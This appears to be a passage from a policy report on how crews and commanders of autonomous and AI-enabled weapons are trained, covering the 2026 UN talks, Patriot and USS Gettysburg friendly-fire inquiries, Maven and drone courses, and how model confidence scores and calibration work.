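None of the three texts requires retraining after a software update. The UN draft is the weakest on certification, which is unsurprising because it has to suit every kind of armed force and needs the agreement of every participating state.

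### The final report of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in early September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticises late changes that Russia, the United States and others demanded. The changes removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to the design and development of weapons.

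These cuts could make training harder even if the training clauses survived intact. An instructor can prepare a crew for a model's mistakes only if the developer has some idea when the model will make them. A state that follows the final text faces less pressure to demand this information from developers. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, emphasised what remained. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he describes a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Neither his summary nor Human Rights Watch's list of deletions mentions the training clauses.

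The chair also clarified that the text covers weapons based on what they can do, regardless of their designers' purpose, according to a United Nations transcript of the last day. A missile battery that can select and engage targets by itself would therefore seem to be covered even if its crew approves every shot.

He also addressed the scattered tank formation. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the weapon picks objects within that class, it is still a lethal autonomous weapon under the text. This definition leaves some doubt about tanks that have driven off separately, but it is clearer than the US directive.

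### What the November conference decided

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. A binding protocol remains possible, but the convention currently places no specific duty on any state to train the operators of autonomous weapons.

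Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several formal meetings were cancelled that week because of Russian objections over procedure.

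The number of supporting states depends on the question. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that favoured starting negotiations on a binding instrument. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution that, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for negotiating an instrument, though some of those states may be content with a non-binding one.

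### A treaty duty or national discretion

Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed treaty negotiations. Austria had told the preparatory meeting in September that leaving the matter to a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. Training rules give this concern some support, because the American directive requires certified operators and the published British policy doesn't.

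Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of human control. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also prefers national guidelines and sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement over these weapons. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. It also objected to any reading that would require states to share source code or training data.

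Britain and China took less definite positions at the preparatory meeting. Britain wanted a broadly supported new mandate that would preserve the September consensus, and China called for one that everyone could accept.

The arguments in these statements concern control and law in general, not training specifically. Secrecy is a reasonable ground for letting each state decide what its courses cover, since a useful syllabus has to describe a particular weapon's weaknesses. It is a weaker reason to reject common rules on competence tests and retraining decisions, because a state could report that it had followed the rules without revealing what the tests contained.

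The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to make the part of the UN draft that contains the first training clause legally binding. Its *Box IV* (2026) asks states to delete an opening phrase that presents the measures in that part as additional to their legal obligations. The deletion would make "appropriate" training a duty, but each state would still decide what was appropriate. If negotiators want the 2028 instrument to change how crews train, they will probably have to make the clause more detailed as well as binding.

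## What have friendly-fire shootdowns shown about crew training?

Directive 3000.09 requires the US military services to certify that operators "have been trained". The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait in March 2003, before this requirement existed, would probably have met it. The British board of inquiry called the crew fully trained but still counted training among the causes of the accident.

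### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reconstructs what happened next.

The Tornado's pilot had just begun to descend towards his base from about 18,000 feet. On the ground, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals, and a symbol on the crew's display showed it coming directly towards them. The battery queried the track by IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no answer. The track now met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.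 They fired, and the missile killed both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names them as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams, the navigator.

According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different intervals. In a minute the crew might have had time to ask another unit about the track, but in ten seconds it could have done little except what it had drilled.

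The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on generic threats rather than on the missiles Iraq had or on how to spot a false alarm. Waiting went against the crew's training, but the board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The board listed eight contributory factors, and training shares one of them with firing doctrine. Several others concern equipment and planning:

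- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that an ordinary descent could match them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that the aircrew didn't know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had to reach battalion headquarters through a radio relay at another battery, and could not see the wider air picture.
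- The planners who wrote the return procedures for aircraft had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The two inquiries' findings are compatible because a crew can follow its training exactly even when that training is wrong.

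### The F/A-18

Patriot units shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in April, after commanders had changed the procedure to prevent another accident. Under the new procedure, batteries left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready" (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before a launch.

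The system then displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so a launcher fired as soon as one was ready. The interceptor, a PAC-3, uses its own seeker as it nears the target, and the seeker found the F/A-18. The pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

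Hawley wrote in earlier reports that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In his 2017 account, the crews were responding to a false track and the jet happened to be nearby, so the computer had not misclassified it. If the later account is right, practice in telling aircraft from missiles would not have helped much. The crews needed to recognise interference, and the tactical director needed to know what his order would do in the mode the batteries were using. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. The standby procedure was also new, so nobody had had much time to practise it.

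Hawley doesn't give a decision time for this case. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted. He thought the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Rare errors and rare targets

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is secret, but a public summary identifies three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Air-defence systems didn't reliably share what they detected, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack better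 than it suited this war.

The board's figures help to explain that last point. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles. US Patriot units made eleven engagements in total, and two of them, or 18 per cent, destroyed a friendly aircraft. Measured against sorties, the error rate was only about one in 20,000, which makes trusting the computer seem sensible. Real missiles were so rare compared with friendly flights that even very rare errors made up a large share of the shots. A crew that knew only the error rate per flight would have had little idea how often to question an alarm.

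Crews had good reasons to trust the system. It engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Still, the board wanted operators to have more control over engagements, which would mean changing the software and displays as well as the training.

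### Hawley's diagnosis

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked the laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry reports, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

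Hawley traced the problem back to decisions made long before the war. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and misclassification is more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told units not to use the automatic mode. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 led the Army to rely on that mode, while it reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley wrote a paper on the risks in 1992, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

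Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information did not reach the training courses or the crews' procedures. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's errors but never tested whether they could. The current directive does not explicitly require that testers' findings reach operators, so the same thing could happen again.

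The Army's board criticised training that consisted of "rote drills". Crews learned to fight an air battle much as they learned to set up the equipment, by mastering a fixed sequence, so they had little practice in judging whether the computer was right. The board said Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard", meaning Table VIII, the entry-level certification. Hawley describes the crews as "brittle", like the software, because both could cope with familiar situations but not unusual ones.

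Hawley had predicted the problem, so he had some motive to see the accidents as confirming his views. But the Defense Science Board's task force reached similar conclusions about trust and operator control, and it finished its work in June 2004, four months before he briefed Vane.

*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more emphasis on how the military buys and develops software. It uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases to support its theory that flaws in that process contribute to military accidents. Hawley partly agrees, complaining that the Pentagon tests most systems too late to redesign them. He also says that project teams tend to dismiss design problems as training issues to fix later, and that for Patriot most of those fixes never came. Blaming crew training can therefore be a way to avoid a more expensive design fix.

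### What Hawley proposed and what the Army adopted

Hawley's main recommendations to Vane were that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and that it develop more expert crews.

In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) proposed that crews first learn to handle straightforward air battles reliably and then move on to ambiguous ones. Hawley and Mares explain that experts under time pressure generally recognise a pattern from earlier experience and check mentally whether the usual response would work, rather than listing and comparing their options. Crews therefore need to practise on many varied cases, with an experienced instructor who explains their mistakes soon afterwards.

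Adding the events of 2003 to the exercises wouldn't be enough, because the next surprise would probably be different. Hawley and Mares also didn't want crews to distrust the system altogether, because that could be fatal in a real missile attack. They thought training should last until a crew reached the required standard rather than for a fixed number of weeks.

The Army tried some of these ideas while preparing a major software build in 2005 and 2006. It tested a new fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, meant to give the people making firing decisions a wider view than two soldiers in a van could get. But friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still common in the test. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley says these human problems were mostly ignored in the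 request to release the software.

By 2017, Hawley reported some progress. The Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and had added oversight of firing decisions. Trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to query the system about a classification. However, courses were not much longer, and most changes were additions to the old curriculum. The Army had not implemented the new approaches to crew training researchers had recommended. Soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they became truly proficient, and crews still made similar mistakes when tests departed from the script.

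Another Army research project built and validated a desktop trainer for Patriot crews' firing decisions. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes it as a tool for less experienced air defenders. The trainer fits Hawley's approach, but it helps only if units make time to use it.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and in 2017 it still controlled every shot. This was perhaps the strictest reform, though it did not involve training. It guards against a crew's bad judgement, but Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives.

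### USS Gettysburg

The Navy had been through a similar reform after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It spent more than ten years studying how crews make decisions. According to Hawley and Mares, one of its conclusions was that ships must train their people both individually and as teams.

On 22 December 2024 another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18F from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. The jet was returning with others from an attack on Houthi targets in Yemen. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the cruiser's crew mistook it for an incoming missile and launched two SM-2 missiles. Nobody died. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an SM-2 narrowly missed another F/A-18, whose crew watched it fall into the sea. The carrier's strike group had entered the Red Sea only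 a week earlier, and the Houthis had just attacked it with drones and anti-ship missiles, which the cruiser's crew had expected to happen later.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) reports the inquiry's finding that the cruiser had lacked opportunities to train with the rest of the strike group. The inquiry also found a lack of "forceful backup" on board, meaning that people did not challenge a mistake firmly enough, and a lack of cohesion across the group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which covers the 152-page investigation itself, also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. By the time commanders saw what was about to happen, it was too late to call "Bittersweet", the Navy's codeword for possible friendly fire.

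The Navy's summary describes a ship that had not practised enough with the aircraft around it. It doesn't mention excessive trust in automation, so the main training fault here was different from Patriot's. Somebody above the ship's captain has to schedule exercises for the whole group, because neither better individual courses nor certifying the cruiser's crew on its own would fix the problem.

### Kuwait in 2026

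At the start of March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US Air Force F-15Es during the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members survived. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that US government data list the three aircraft as losses to friendly fire.

Early reports suggested that surface-to-air missiles had brought down the jets. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) instead relays a Wall Street Journal account, from sources familiar with the initial incident reports, that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired three missiles at them. Kuwaiti forces were already on edge because an Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers. Central Command declined to comment during its investigation, and no official findings appear to be public. If the Journal's sources are right, the incident has more to do with how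 pilots identify targets than with how crews supervise an automated battery.

### Training faults and other faults

The inquiries describe several kinds of failure in each of the other three cases.

| Kind of fault | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Little practice at spotting false alarms; crew taught to trust the system | Crews taught to trust the system; tactical director unaware or forgetful of the firing mode | Too little training with the strike group |
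| Identification and other equipment | Broad classification criteria; faulty IFF on the aircraft; missing IFF codes | False track caused by interference | Failed equipment, according to Air Force Times |
| Networks | No direct link to battalion headquarters | Poor sharing of data between air-defence systems in general | None named in the Navy's summary |
| Command and procedures | Loose rules of engagement; poor aircraft routing | Launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode | Lack of forceful backup and of cohesion |

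A working IFF reply would have saved the Tornado regardless of the missile crew's training. But once the equipment had failed, only the crew could have prevented the shot, and they had little preparation for doing so. In the F/A-18 case, training on the firing modes might have prevented the launch. A design that required confirmation before a newly readied launcher fired might also have prevented it, without depending on anyone's memory.

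Hawley himself came to doubt how much training can achieve. He warns that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is effectively fully automatic, but he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise such systems. People are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. His doubts are a good reason to fix the identification equipment and the networks first, and to treat the crew as a last safeguard that will sometimes fail.

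The inquiries also can't measure how much difference better training would have made, because they have no differently trained crew to compare with. Experiments on automation bias can compare people with different training, though the participants are usually under much less pressure.

### Written rules and learned models

Patriot used written rules to classify the Tornado, so the board could identify the criteria that the aircraft's descent had met and conclude that they should have been much tighter. If a learned model made the same mistake, investigators might find no single criterion to correct.

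The crew's difficulties probably carry over to machine-learning-enabled systems better than the technical ones do. Long periods without an error encourage trust in any machine, and a crew with a minute to decide is short of time whether the symbol on its display comes from a rule or a learned model. Interference can also create a false track before the system classifies anything. In 2007 Hawley noted that developers were looking to artificial intelligence, among other technical fixes, to make Patriot's automation more reliable. He thought they were neglecting how reliable the computer and its crew were together.

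## What are operators and commanders taught today?

Before the 2003 shootdowns, testers knew that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' courses didn't cover this. The courses that US forces now run for drones and targeting software may have a similar gap. Most of their published content is about operating the equipment, such as flying a drone or finding data on a map. Some of it is general AI literacy, which covers how developers build models and why any model makes mistakes. Operators also need to know how the particular model they will use fails, such as which vehicles it confuses or in what weather it stops working, but no public course description clearly includes this.

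That doesn't prove nobody does. A list of a model's weaknesses would help an enemy, so the services have good reason to keep it secret. They also hold much of their course material on restricted networks.

### Courses for Maven users

Many more people now use Maven. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about 5,500 Marines used it in the month before an August training summit. A licence agreed on 1 October then opened it to every Marine command, including the reserves. Defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, an average of one every three minutes, though many teams presumably worked in parallel. The Marine Corps keeps its Maven training materials on Intelink, a secure government website, so outsiders can't judge them.

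The Army has published more. Its standard Maven curriculum has a six-hour course for operators and a 40-hour course for "builders", who make new applications inside Maven, according to DVIDS's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026). A manual with 70 tutorial videos and a chatbot supports both courses. In March, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) had described plans for an eight-hour operator course, so the Army seems to have shortened the course before units received it.

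In June 2026 Army instructors took the curriculum to a support group in Puerto Rico and trained twelve soldiers. The operator course concentrated on basic mapping and on laying different sets of data over a map. DVIDS describes Maven as software that detects, tracks and flags targets in real time, but its account of the course doesn't mention any training in how to check a flagged target. Omitting this may be reasonable for a support group, which probably needs maps of its own convoys more than lists of targets. It would be a serious omission for a targeting cell, and the Army describes the six-hour course as its standard course for operators.

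Builders learn to bring data into Maven, transform it and display it. DVIDS's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (2026) quotes one of the course's developers, who intends every graduate to be able to start building applications and AI agents for their unit or commander. A staff officer who does this becomes a small-scale software developer. Someone then has to find out when the agent gives wrong answers, and the only person in the unit who can may be the officer who built it after five days of learning the software.

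The most detailed public syllabus for Maven is USAREUR-AF's *Course Syllabus* (2026). It carries the name of US Army Europe and Africa, but its pages are marked as an unofficial draft and its origin is unconfirmed. If it is genuine, a beginner's course might address the limits of AI in one 45-minute block of an eight-hour day. That block covers submitting a query to Maven's AI assistant, the limitations of its output and its authorised uses.

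The day ends with a graded exercise of six tasks. Students find a dashboard, filter its data, identify the unit with the worst equipment readiness, export the result, bookmark a second dashboard and state a dataset's classification marking. To pass, they need to complete five of the six tasks, including filtering, export and classification. According to a tip for students, the exercise "tests interface use, not trusting the AI output". A student could therefore pass without showing that they can recognise when the AI output is wrong.

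A companion web page, USAREUR-AF's *Maven User Manual* (2026), has the same unconfirmed origin. It tells users that they don't need to know how the underlying Palantir platform works, "just how to use it", and advises them to report data that looks wrong to their unit's data steward. It also asks instructors to add the software updates of early 2026 to their practical exercises. At the beginner's level, these updates include a choice of background colours and chat sessions that persist when the user switches tabs. Revising the exercises after each release is good practice, but users can see these changes, unlike most effects of retraining a detection model.

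### The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's course

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, comes closer to teaching how models fail. It manages development of Maven's computer-vision models, and in spring 2024 it launched a course called GEOINT Responsible AI Training, or GREAT, with one version for developers and another for users. Anna Rubinstein, who led the work, had directed testing and evaluation for Maven. In DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly*, she said that people need to understand where a model will succeed and where it will fail, "so we know where to look for problems to emerge".

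Lessons follow a model from requirements through data and testing to deployment. Students then join an imaginary red team, a group that looks for a system's weaknesses, and examine a model that has raised concerns. They work through three rounds, each with a new twist in the scenario. The exercise gives them practice in investigating a faulty model, which none of the Maven courses appears to offer. But the agency has not published the scenario, so it is unclear whether the model is one its analysts use. If it is invented, students learn how to look for failures in general but still have to discover those of their own software.

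In 2024 the course was compulsory only for the agency's data and digital innovation directorate and optional for everyone else. NGA planned to extend it eventually to anyone in the wider geospatial-intelligence community who codes or uses such AI. Officials told DefenseScoop that they wanted to turn the training into an official certification, and NGA's undated web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes the certification programme as one the agency is establishing. NGA also planned to ask everyone taking the certification to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly, though signing a pledge does not demonstrate skill.

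Mark Munsell, then the agency's director of data and digital innovation, pointed out that the agency has always trained and qualified the people who derive precise coordinates from imagery for guided weapons. A wrong classification, like a wrong coordinate, can send a weapon to the wrong place, so there is a strong case for testing the people who accept classifications just as formally.

### Attack-drone courses

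The Army trains attack-drone operators in a three-week course, the Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course at Fort Rucker, Alabama, which took its first 28 students in August 2025. A captain built the course from scratch in 90 days, according to Army Times' *Fort Rucker launches its first ever advanced drone training course* (2025). *Fort Rucker's Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course ramps up tactical drone training* (Herlick, 2026) reports that live engagements have since risen from 5 to 12, and that students now finish with an exercise that includes close-quarters fighting. The course runs six times a year, which would produce about 170 graduates if classes stay the same size.

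Most of these students learn to fly first-person-view drones, which the pilot steers using live video shown in goggles. If the pilot steers all the way to the target, no machine-learning model helps choose the target, so a course on flying and tactics covers most of what the pilot needs to know.

Some Army courses already use drones with more AI on board. EIN Presswire's *USAMPS tailors new advanced UAS operator training to meet MP-specific warfighting demands* describes a two-week course that certifies military police soldiers on an "AI-driven drone" that can navigate inside buildings. Students fly through shipping containers and multi-room structures, and use thermal cameras at night. The AI steers the drone but doesn't select targets. Operators would still benefit from knowing what causes its navigation to fail, and practice flights in difficult buildings may teach them some of this incidentally.

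The U.S. Marine Corps has published the most complete set of requirements. Its December 2025 order, *Approved Training Requirements for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, sets up six pilot courses.

| Course | Main entry requirements | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Drone Operator | Online basic qualification; 20 hours on a simulator | 80 hours |
| Attack Drone Operator | Basic Drone Operator certificate | 120 hours |
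| Payload Specialist (prepares warheads) | None | 40 hours |
| Attack Drone Instructor | Attack Drone Operator and Payload Specialist certificates; 100 hours on a simulator and 25 of live flight | 80 hours |
| Payload Specialist Instructor | Payload Specialist certificate | In development |
| Attack Drone Leader | Rank of sergeant or above | 16 hours |

Each course leads to a certificate, and two more certificates cover those who train instructors. Experienced Marines can apply for a certificate without taking the course, and regional training centres may certify them against a performance checklist. Marines who take the course must complete it, but the order sets no pass mark. Schools can add their own standards. For example, 1st Marine Division's *Attack Drone Operators Course* (2026) expects students to keep an average of 80 per cent over 15 days of classes, simulator sessions and live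 flights.

The U.S. Marine Corps intends these courses to teach skills that apply to any small drone. A certified attack-drone operator may use lethal drones bought outside the normal acquisition programmes, following existing manuals and range rules. The order doesn't mention learned models. As written, it appears to let a Marine who earned the certificate by flying a drone by hand use one that recognises and follows targets itself, without taking another course. The Pentagon's autonomy directive would require training specific to that drone. The manuals the order relies on may close this gap, and the Marine Corps expects the courses to change as new kinds of drone arrive. Formal versions of most of the courses were due by 1 July 2026.

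The order also sets no expiry date for the certificates. The Marine Corps had no central system for recording simulator and flight hours when it issued the order, so units were to keep them in each Marine's file. All Army units log small-drone flights and qualifications in a central online database, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Benning prepares Soldiers to fly, fight with drones* (2025). Such a record would make it much easier to find out who has flown recently, or who trained on an old version of the software.

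### What commanders learn

The people who direct or authorise the use of these systems usually get much less training than those who operate them. A Marine attack-drone operator needs 220 hours, including simulator time and the basic course, while the Attack Drone Leader course takes 16 hours. It covers threat assessment, system capabilities, and how to fit drones into a plan of fire and movement. Graduates may plan and resource the use of attack drones, but the certificate doesn't by itself authorise them to approve a strike. The Marine Corps is going beyond the Pentagon's directive, which requires certificates only for operators. But the Marine Corps order doesn't list the system's limitations as a subject, and an officer needs to know these as well as its capabilities when deciding whether to launch.

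The Army offers senior leaders a two-hour classified overview of Maven. The unconfirmed European draft proposes a full day for battalion commanders and their equivalents. They would watch the software without operating it, and learn to judge its products "operationally, not technically". The final 45 minutes would cover questions to ask about data products, the workforce and AI.

Commanders need to know less than operators about using the controls. The shortness of their courses would be less of a problem if the time went to what the software gets wrong and how the staff should check it. Half an hour on one model's ten most common mistakes might help a commander more than a day on how data moves through the platform.

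Officers may learn more at Army schools. Stenson reports plans to add Maven to the core curriculum of the Command and General Staff College, where majors and other mid-career officers study, and to the School of Command Preparation. At the staff college, the stated aim is for graduates to be proficient with the systems their units use.

The staff college also began an elective on AI in spring 2026. The course teaches general AI literacy, and students also build AI agents for Army problems. According to the U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (2026), instructors present AI as a weapon that a soldier must understand before using, like a rifle, including what to do when it malfunctions. The comparison is useful but limited, because a soldier knows when a rifle has jammed, while a wrong classification can look exactly like a right one. Noticing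 the malfunction is therefore the harder lesson. The course is also optional, so the officers most inclined to trust a machine may not take it. The national-security AI curriculum that the White House ordered in June 2026 could reach more of them.

### Signs that training has come late

Outside scrutiny of this training is hard to find. The inspectors general of the Pentagon and the NGA have evaluated how well the agency integrated Maven into its operations and, according to MeriTalk, how well it "fielded the technology to DoD mission areas", which could include whether users were ready for it. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) classified the whole report in February and released no redacted version. Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* lists a single recommendation, which is still open and also classified,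 so outsiders cannot tell whether it concerns training.

The people who run the courses have been more open about the problem. The Army's lead for Maven training told Stenson that the Army had to deliver training as quickly as possible because it was fielding the software so fast. At Fort Drum, the 10th Mountain Division wrote its own builder course because the Army's schools could not produce enough trained builders for Maven, according to EIN Presswire's *Building the Builders*. The Army then adopted it. In Puerto Rico, the support group's training ended on 6 June and an exercise began the next day.

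Trainers have an interest in asking for more training, but they are also the first to see the shortage. They mostly describe too few people who can work the software. None of them complains in public that users don't know when its models are wrong, perhaps because a unit notices immediately when nobody can log in but may not notice for months that its staff accept bad classifications.

### Career fields and the Autonomous Warfare Command

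Short courses would matter less if people stayed with the same equipment for years, and the Pentagon now wants more people to have such careers. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up its own component of the command.

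The Army was the first to order changes. On 1 October its acting secretary, Adam Telle, directed it to expand its career fields for unmanned systems and robotics, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. He also ordered new units for autonomous systems, including training formations, in aviation, armour, artillery and other branches.

The planning team's memorandum sets a 4 December deadline for instructing all the services on robotics career fields. The one-page memo, as Vincent describes it, doesn't specify what people in those fields will study. The team also planned to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by 31 December and to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. If Congress doesn't legislate, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

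The new organisation could help supply the failure cases that current courses seem to lack. Greenberg Traurig identifies an existing joint task force for autonomous warfare as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. If the same organisation tests a weapon and trains its crews, the testers' findings can reach those crews more directly than they could with Patriot.

Time is the main difficulty. The Army's order calls for faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028. That year begins on 1 October 2027, the day the command should also reach initial operating capability. Instructions issued in December 2026 leave about ten months to prepare people. Fort Rucker built a course on flying and tactics in only three months, but a course on how a particular model fails also requires test results for that model, which may not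 exist for some of these weapons by October 2027.

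## What does a confidence score tell an operator?

A course on how a particular model fails would have to explain the confidence score that the display may show beside each detection. Suppose a drone operator's screen shows a box around a vehicle, labelled "tank, 0.90". The score means what most people would take it to mean, a 90 per cent chance that the vehicle is a tank, only if the developers have checked the model's scores against real outcomes in conditions like the ones the operator now faces. Even then, the figure can be far too high in a place where tanks are rare.

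The public measurements below all come from civilian models, many of them for self-driving cars. Armed forces may test their own models in the same way without publishing the results. The same mathematics applies to a weapon's model, but the percentages would be different.

### How a model produces the number

A classifier first computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class it knows. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. If $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, the score for that class is

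$$s_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits for a vehicle are 4 for tank, 2 for lorry and 1 for car. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives scores of 0.84 for tank, 0.11 for lorry and 0.04 for car. The display would normally show only the top result.

Softmax makes these numbers add up to one, as probabilities do, even if the model has learned nothing. The formula doesn't compare the 0.84 with how often the model is right. Training can also push the scores too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by making the network more confident about them. The network makes more mistakes on new images than on the training images, but its scores stay high.

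A detector also has to find the objects. It proposes many boxes, gives each one a score, removes near-duplicates and hides the boxes that score below a threshold. The last two steps can change what the scores mean. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that in Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, the scores for objects were too low before these steps and too high afterwards.

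### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence scores agree with how often the outputs that carry them are correct. Of 100 detections with a score of 0.80, about 80 should be right. Testers usually check this by sorting the outputs into bins by score and comparing each bin's average score with the share of its outputs that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

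$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the total number of outputs, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, acc is the share that were correct and conf is the average score. An invented test with 1,000 detections shows how it works:

| Average score in bin | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
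| 0.55 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| All | 1,000 | 705 | | | ECE = 0.105 |

The ECE is 10.5 per cent, but the gap between score and accuracy is larger for an operator who acts only on the highest scores. One in five of those detections is wrong, when the score implies one in twenty. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin (15 points here).

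A calibrated model can still be useless. If half the vehicles in a test are targets, a model that gives every vehicle a score of 0.50 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its scores don't help the operator distinguish targets from other vehicles.

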